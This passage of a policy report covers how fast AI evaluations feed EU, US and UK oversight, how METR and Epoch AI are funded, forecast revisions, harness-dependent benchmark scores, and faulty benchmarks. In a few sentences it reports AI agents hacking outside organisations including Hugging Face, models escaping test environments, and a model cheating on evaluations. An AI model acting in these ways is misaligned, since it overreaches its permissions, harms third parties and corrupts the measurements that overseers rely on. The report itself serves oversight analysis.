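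It may also struggle to carry out many evaluations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

The panel can also ask for company documents if at least 20 members agree. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary, and only the panel member leading the task and the assigned contributors can see the documents. Most people voting on an alert might therefore not have seen all the evidence.

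#### No reported alert so far

No public reports of an Article 90 alert had appeared by late November 2026. The regulation's list of what the panel must publish doesn't expressly mention alerts, so a confidential one is possible.

The AI Office began investigating without a formal alert. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the office's first formal requests for information to 29 August, less than four weeks after it gained its investigatory powers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

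The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and afterwards supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

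The AI Act may not cover the incidents that prompted these questions. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that it generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. If Huijts is right, the panel could send a well-founded alert about such a model, and the AI Office might have to close the alert for lack of authority. Yet an early warning would be most useful for a model that is dangerous before its release.

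### Comparing the three

| | Key Updates | Institute for Progress analysis | Article 90 alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About two months after the newest evidence | Probably two months or more after the letter | No deadline for the panel, then two weeks for a decision |
| Who controls the content | Bengio, with comments from government representatives | The think tank | A majority of the panel |
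| Main audience | Governments worldwide | Congress and the White House | The AI Office |
| Duty to respond | None | None | Must decide, but may take no action |
| Evidence of influence | No decision clearly linked to either update | No recommendation clearly adopted because of it | No reported alert, but the panel shaped questions to two companies |

The three sources of advice are independent in different ways. The Key Updates depend on government support, although governments don't control the text. The Institute for Progress is free to say what it likes, but chose its own reviewers and thanks only two people for comments. Both relied on AI companies for important evidence. The EU has the strictest formal rules. Panel members can't work for a developer or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence, and they must publicly declare their interests. But the Commission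 appoints the members, and its AI Office decides what to do with their alerts.

The same small group of experts also appears repeatedly. The European Commission lists Bengio among the panel's members, along with Maksym Andriushchenko, who helped write the second Key Update, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three people who investigated OpenAI's agents in August. This gives the panel unusually good knowledge of the evidence, but agreement between a Key Update and the panel would be weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups.

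A general review's influence is hard to trace because officials may read it without citing it. The backing of 30 countries shows that the Key Updates can reach governments, but not that any government changed its plans. If Congress gave CAISI a larger budget, it would be similarly hard to tell whether the Institute for Progress's proposal had persuaded it, because the America First Policy Institute has also recommended $50 million to $100 million a year.

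The European panel has the clearest record of influence, though through ordinary advice rather than an alert. The AI Office was using its powers before the panel's special meeting in October. The panel's questions affected what OpenAI and Anthropic had to disclose, but probably not the decision to investigate them.

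## How funders pay for and use rapid assessments

A company can release a model at any time, so the groups that assess models need to keep staff and tests ready. METR and Epoch AI fund this mainly through philanthropic donations, but they have opposite policies on taking money from AI companies.

### Who pays METR and Epoch AI

Epoch AI's biggest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, including about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022. The other donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has provided roughly 96% of the total. Coefficient Giving's latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is more than eleven times its first.

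METR has a wider range of donors. According to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR was to get about $17 million through that project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. METR also thanks foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI, but it doesn't list amounts for them, so one donor could provide most of the money.

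METR has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. If all 35 earned that much, the commitments would cover their pay of $17.6 million a year for about four years. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, said the problem was a shortage of talent rather than money.

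Money used to be a greater constraint. An earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, said that fundraising somewhat limited METR's recruitment because AI companies were offering researchers such high pay.

### Government budgets

AISI's £66 million a year is roughly what the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI, which has less than a third of AISI's staff.

Governments also buy help from the non-profits. The EU AI Office pays METR for advice on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, and Epoch AI lists the office as a client. AISI's parent department has hired Epoch AI as a consultant.

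A government team doesn't need donors, but it does need permission from ministers or officials to publish. More money wouldn't have helped CAISI when the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments.

### Why ordinary project grants fit badly

An ordinary project grant pays for defined work over an agreed period, so an applicant seeking one for a rapid assessment would have to describe a model that might not exist yet. In January 2026, for example, hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have applied for money to test Mythos in April. A funder that took two months to approve an assessment of GLM-5.2 would also have been far too late, because CAISI assessed the model within 22 days.

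A rapid assessment also requires tests that already exist. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, warned that even the enlarged set of time-horizon tasks was nearly too easy for the models, and that METR would have to design longer tasks. By May, the existing set was too easy for Mythos.

Longer tasks are expensive because METR compares models with skilled people. Suppose it wants 50 new tasks that each take 100 hours, and pays three professionals $100 an hour to do each one:

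50 × 100 × 3 × $100 = $1.5 million

That excludes the cost of designing the tasks and checking the scoring. METR would have to spend the money months before it knew which model it would test.

The computing costs of a rapid assessment all come due once the model is available. Wijk and colleagues valued the free model use in their August investigation of OpenAI's agents at about $400,000. If they had needed to pay for it, they could hardly have waited for a grant committee's next meeting.

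A short grant doesn't solve the staffing problem either. Few researchers would leave a well-paid job for six weeks of work on one model.

### Grants that fit better

Epoch AI has received several kinds of grant, which suit different parts of the work.

| Kind of grant | Example | Amount | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support | Coefficient Giving, October 2026 | $22.7 million | Keeping a team together between releases |
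| Computing budget | Coefficient Giving, July 2026 | $600,000 | Running tests at short notice |
| Large project | Coefficient Giving's grant for a public data centre tracker, March 2026 | $2.74 million | Collecting the same data for years |
| Small project | Leopold Aschenbrenner's grant for a benchmark pilot, January 2025 | $200,000 | Trying out a new test |
| Repair | Coefficient Giving's grant to improve a mathematics benchmark, March 2025 | $70,000 | Fixing a test that people already use |

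General support fits rapid assessments best. The grantee already has the money when a model appears, so it hardly matters how long the funder took to decide. About 93% of Coefficient Giving's funding for Epoch AI was general support, including the first grant of $1.96 million, which is recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022).

The drawback is that the funder has to trust the organisation to choose its own work. If the organisation chooses badly, the funder may not find out until the grant is up for renewal.

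A standing call for proposals, such as Coefficient Giving's, gives more control to funders, who can describe the tests they think are missing and compare the applications. This is a sensible way to pay for new benchmarks, which take months to build anyway, but it is much less useful for an assessment due in three weeks.

Small grants from individuals can be quicker because one person can decide. Aschenbrenner made his grant through Manifund, a website where individuals fund projects. A grant of $200,000 can pay for a pilot, but someone then has to maintain the benchmark and run it on every new model. Without a larger funder to pay for that work, even a good pilot may be out of date within a year.

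### Refusing the companies' money

METR assesses whether AI companies are managing serious risks, so it has a strong reason not to depend on them for income. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and, according to METR's *Featured Research*, takes no payment for its risk assessments. It has also tightened its rules on individual donors. The earlier fundraising post allowed donations from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, provided these donations made up less than half of METR's funding. The current rule, in METR's *Why donate?*, bars donations from all employees of frontier AI companies.

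METR accepts free tokens from AI companies. With $71 million in commitments, it could presumably pay for many of them itself. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model from an unwilling company, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties like these to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

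Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block their reports. It can still ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model design details, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

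These terms are much better than those for METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve, but they don't resolve the objections about social ties and staffing. Six people are about a sixth of METR's staff, and OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

Epoch AI does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients, and it spends any profit mainly on its public research. When deciding whether to take on a client, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes.

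OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and was the only AI company with access to them. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* says this arrangement reduced confidence in OpenAI's scores, and that Epoch AI made a mistake in how it disclosed the funding. Epoch AI has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give companies equal access to them. OpenAI remains a client, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data.

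METR's policy of refusing payment is safer for judging whether a company is dangerous. The case for refusing is weaker when anyone can check the result, as they can with most of Epoch AI's estimate of DeepSeek's training costs. Accepting payment for FrontierMath is harder to defend, because outsiders couldn't see the problems and the client was one of the companies whose models were tested.

### From new measurements to a forecast

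Funders want to know how soon AI will be able to do certain kinds of work, as well as what it can do now. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to answer this partly with METR's data. It predicts when there will be an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

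AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had switched to METR's enlarged task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

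A simplified calculation helps to separate these changes:

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If a working year is 2,000 hours, steady doubling gives these dates:

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 68 | October 2031 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 49 | March 2030 |
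| 1 year | 4 months | 43 | September 2029 |

The faster doubling time brings the date forward by about 19 months, and the easier requirement by another 6. All the dates are later than Kokotajlo's, presumably because AI can speed up its own development in his model. But the calculation suggests that the easier requirement accounts for about a quarter of the change.

His colleague Eli Lifland's median forecast also moved, from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update reports no change in Lifland's requirement, but his estimate of the doubling time had fallen from 5.5 to 4.5 months.

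Part of the revision came from a change in how METR measured the trend, since its enlarged suite showed a faster trend than the old one. Kokotajlo also counted Opus 4.6 twice, as a data point in the trend and as his reason for relaxing the requirement. That isn't necessarily wrong, since a model can be more useful than its score suggests, but it gives a lot of influence to one model, whose time horizon METR could estimate only very roughly.

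The AI Futures Project's next update, in August, added forecasting methods that didn't rely on METR's time horizons, and its forecast dates moved slightly earlier again. On 30 September Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had relied heavily on METR's measurements, testified to a Senate subcommittee.

Funders can also consult the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median date for artificial general intelligence is far later than the forecast for an Automated Coder. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because an Automated Coder only has to replace software engineers, while general intelligence would also have to do many other kinds of work. Even so, a funder who reads only one forecast will get a very different idea of how much time is left depending on which one it is.

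New evidence hasn't brought forecasters closer together. thezvi reported that METR's November study of Anthropic persuaded many people to expect faster progress. That same month, Naam found that the length of real tasks at OpenAI that models could handle with 80% success had grown much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR's study and Naam's analysis covered different companies, and Naam noted that Anthropic hadn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

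### From a forecast to a grant

A new forecast changes only some funding decisions. Suppose a funder is considering a project to build better tests that would finish in early 2029. If the median forecast for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, the tests would probably arrive after it instead of before. The change matters much less for a project that finishes in 2027, which would probably be in time either way.

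Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder is mid-2028, so he sees a 50% chance that it arrives later. The funder could ask the team to deliver some usable tests every year, which would make sense under either forecast.

It is hard to document that an assessment changed a grant, because grant records usually give the amount and purpose but not the evidence that persuaded the funder. Donors may have backed METR because of its work on time horizons, because of the attack on Hugging Face, or because they already worried about AI. A funder could make its reasoning easier to check by writing down beforehand which results would lead it to spend more, spend less or switch to another project.

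Britain's AI minister said that AISI, which assesses AI capabilities, would help direct the country's $675 million Sovereign AI fund, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. The fund is several times AISI's annual budget. AISI's technical knowledge should help the fund avoid companies that make exaggerated claims, but the institute might later have to test a product it had helped finance.

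### Whether funders choose the questions

Open Philanthropy classified its 2022 grant to Epoch AI under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". METR's stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI. People who consider that risk far-fetched are unlikely to give METR much money. Funders who care more about unemployment or bad medical advice would probably pay for different tests.

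In response to concerns about donor influence, METR says it has many independent donors. Epoch AI says it doesn't lobby or make policy recommendations, and that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world. These are reasonable protections against a donor who wants a particular result, but donors can still fund only the groups that ask the questions those donors care about.

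Some evidence suggests that the groups publish results even when they don't support a donor's worries about AI. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also refused to endorse its own 270-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, though that figure would have made a much more alarming headline.

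Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it another financial interest. Shareholders and donors who fear AI may both welcome evidence that AI is becoming very powerful, although for opposite reasons, so the investments don't offset the donors' influence.

More donors would help only if some of them had different concerns from existing donors. A sceptical funder, for example, could pay METR or Epoch AI to test each new model on the messy, open-ended work that Naam thinks models handle badly.

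## What quick tests miss and slower studies catch

Epoch AI's estimate of R1's training cost relied on a badly wrong batch size. The error came to light eight months later, when DeepSeek published the real figure. Testers rarely get such a clear correction. More often, they learn that a score was misleading when someone reruns the model with a different harness or checks the benchmark's answer key. This can take many months, and officials may rely on the score in the meantime.

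### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of simple turn-based computer games. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

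The harnesses differ mainly in what information they let the model keep. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a game's record when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
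|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores were measured at different levels of reasoning effort. When effort is held equal, the elicitation gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

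OpenAI had complained about the harness five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI obviously wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its complaint.

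The Standard score is better for comparing different companies' models because every model plays under the same conditions. It isn't perfectly fair, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may lose more than others when the harness discards that reasoning. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings customers use, which could also work if every model gets its developer's best settings.

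Scores from different harnesses aren't comparable. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web did this in its launch coverage, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still far ahead of Sol.

The higher score is more useful for judging risk, because someone who wants to misuse a model will choose whatever harness works best, and OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT. Testers should also give the model more tools. When another harness let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote software for each game, such as a program to find routes through a maze. Puzzle games are a poor measure of danger, but a cyber test could underestimate a model just as badly if its harness doesn't retain the model's earlier context.

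Neither score shows that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra didn't. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

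### Benchmarks with wrong answers

A better harness can't fix a test that rejects correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, which CAISI used to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, has 500 problems based on real faults in open-source software. A model has to correct the fault, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after three engineers reviewed each candidate problem.

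The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) came 18 months later. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the instructions. Others checked for repairs that the model hadn't been asked to make.

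It would be wrong to say that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty, because OpenAI deliberately examined hard problems. The audit supports a smaller minimum:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 problems

82 ÷ 500 ≈ 16%

A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were already within about five points of that, so a better model had little room to show its advantage.

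The 84% isn't a strict limit, because models can sometimes pass a faulty test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a feature from a later version of the software, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about that feature. Nobody can therefore tell from the score alone how much faulty tests lowered it and how much remembered answers raised it.

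OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs.

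FrontierMath had a similar problem. Epoch AI was already testing models on an early version of the mathematics benchmark in late 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share rose to 42% after people checked the set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed on 12 June. Many of the errors had therefore gone unnoticed for about a year and a half.

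Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after FrontierMath was corrected, scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed similar. The original scores were therefore still a reasonable guide to which model was best, but they probably understated how much mathematics AI could do.

It is possible to work out how large the error could have been for one model. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, or 38%. Epoch AI later corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 41 private ones. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 Pro had answered all 12 of the corrected problems properly the first time and had solved none of those removed:

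(18 + 12) ÷ 41 ≈ 73%

The true understatement was probably smaller. The model may also have got too much credit for one solution, because it seems to have found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work.

Testing a model soon after its release can also introduce errors. The notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explain that connections to newly released models sometimes failed, and that Epoch AI marked an answer wrong if repeated attempts failed. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 answers failed this way, so its published score of 19% could have been as high as 25%. Grok 4 scored 2% with eight failed connections. It would have scored 19% in the unlikely case that it solved all eight of those problems.

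According to its published notes, Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It reran only some recent, strong models, so older scores may reflect the smaller budget.

### What a test of novices found

Even a sound benchmark measures only the model. Officials who worry about biological weapons want to know whether AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, which also depends on the people. AISI found that AI helped non-experts write workable laboratory protocols, but someone who can write a protocol may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

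A randomised trial in mid-2025 tested 153 novices on practical work. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, a difference of one person.

However, the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people finished. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

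Results for individual tasks are more informative, because people who never finished the sequence still succeeded at parts of it. AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so its effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The trial therefore didn't establish that AI makes novices 40% more successful, or that it doesn't help them.

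Still, the result usefully corrects the protocol-writing study. It suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to provide a very large benefit, at least to novices doing these tasks.

The trial's results didn't appear until February 2026, when newer models were already in use. An official reading them that month could learn roughly how much the previous summer's models had helped novices. To apply the results to current models, the official would have to assume that better benchmark scores hadn't changed how much help a novice gets, which is what the trial was supposed to test.

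### Trends that new models broke

Officials can try to account for newer models by extending a trend. AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months. By May 2026, newer models had exceeded both trends.

The difference between these estimates quickly becomes large. If a model can manage one-hour tasks today, an 8-month doubling time implies tasks of 2.8 hours in a year:

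2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the answer is 5.9 hours.

A few models, especially the latest ones, can change a trend a lot. Suppose three models appear in months 0, 6 and 12, with time horizons of 10, 17 and 28 minutes. Their horizons double about every 8 months, so a model released in month 16 should reach about 40 minutes. If it reaches 80 minutes instead, and an analyst fits a new trend line to all four models, the doubling time drops to about 5.7 months.

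This could mean that progress has sped up, or that one developer has released an unusually good model. Measurement error can produce the same result, especially when samples are as small as AISI's for Mythos or a model cheats as often as Sol.

Waiting for more models would make the estimate steadier, but not necessarily better for planning. AISI's 8-month figure, the slower of the two estimates, turned out to be the more misleading. A defender deciding how soon to act should use the faster estimate and treat even that as possibly too slow. Someone who wants to know whether progress has permanently accelerated has to wait for several more releases, preferably from different companies.

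### Academic papers about old models

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found in *Frontier Lag* that academic papers often describe models well behind the best ones available at the time of testing. Officials therefore can't simply use rapid assessments as a stopgap and switch to slower academic work when it appears, even if it is more accurate.

They searched for papers on large language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 and got 112,303 results. They used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts, which identified 18,574 papers that had tested named models on practical tasks, mainly in medicine, law, programming, education and science. The two researchers checked a sample of its classifications against their own. They then used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

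The median gap was 10.45 index points, or roughly 11 months of progress at the index's rate of increase between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the main model in these papers was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

The 10.45 figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Perhaps researchers who record the date are more careful to choose a recent model, or the 180-day assumption makes the other papers look more outdated than they were.

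An official reading a new paper wants to know how far the model it tested trails the best one on the day of publication. As a close estimate of this, Gringras and Salahshoor also calculated the gap with no assumed delay. They got 14.84 points, or nearly 16 months of progress at the same rate. Faster publication alone wouldn't remove the gap, because part of it comes from researchers choosing a cheaper or weaker model when its developer already offered a better one.

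Testing old models is a bigger problem when papers don't clearly limit their conclusions to those models, and about 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. Many papers also left out the settings. Among those that tested models with a reasoning mode and had usable full text, only 21.2% reported whether that mode was on. Someone who reads that "AI cannot diagnose patients reliably" may have no way to tell that the researchers tested a cheap model with its best features turned off.

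Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the experiments with newer models, so their audit doesn't show that any particular paper reached a wrong conclusion. They expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models but found no significant sign of this, so a pessimistic conclusion isn't enough reason to dismiss a paper. It makes sense to check the model's name, the test date and the settings, and to ask for a repeat if a decision depends on the result.

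Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details. Funders could make it a condition of their grants, and completing it would take researchers very little effort. Studies would still test older models, but readers could see how old those models were.

### Days, months or a year

How long an assessment should take depends on the question as well as the deadline.

| Time available | Question it can answer | Question it should leave open |
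|---|---|---|
| Days | Can the model do at least as much as earlier models on tests that already exist? | What is the most it can do? |
| Months | How much do the harness, the token budget and faults in the test change the score? | Does the model change what people achieve in practice? |
| A year | Did access to a particular model help people do real work? | What can the newest model do? |

A few days of testing are enough to justify a precaution that is easy for officials to adopt and reverse. If a model completes a simulated attack without cheating, further testing won't change that result. A failure is much less reliable evidence of what the model can do, so officials shouldn't relax a safeguard because a model failed a test in the first week.

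Over a few months, testers can rerun the model with its developer's preferred settings and have specialists check the tasks it failed. They should also check some tasks it passed, since a model can pass because the test was lenient or because it had memorized the answer. A comparison between two countries' models is worth this delay if the result will influence export controls for years.

Studies of novices, jobs or medical care may take a year because people need time to learn, work and recover. To make it less likely that the model is outdated by the time results appear, researchers can prepare the tasks, get ethical approval and arrange recruitment before choosing a model. If they later repeat the same trial with a newer model and another group without AI, they can tell whether the effect has changed. Without that second comparison group, a higher success rate might only mean that the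 new participants were better at laboratory work.
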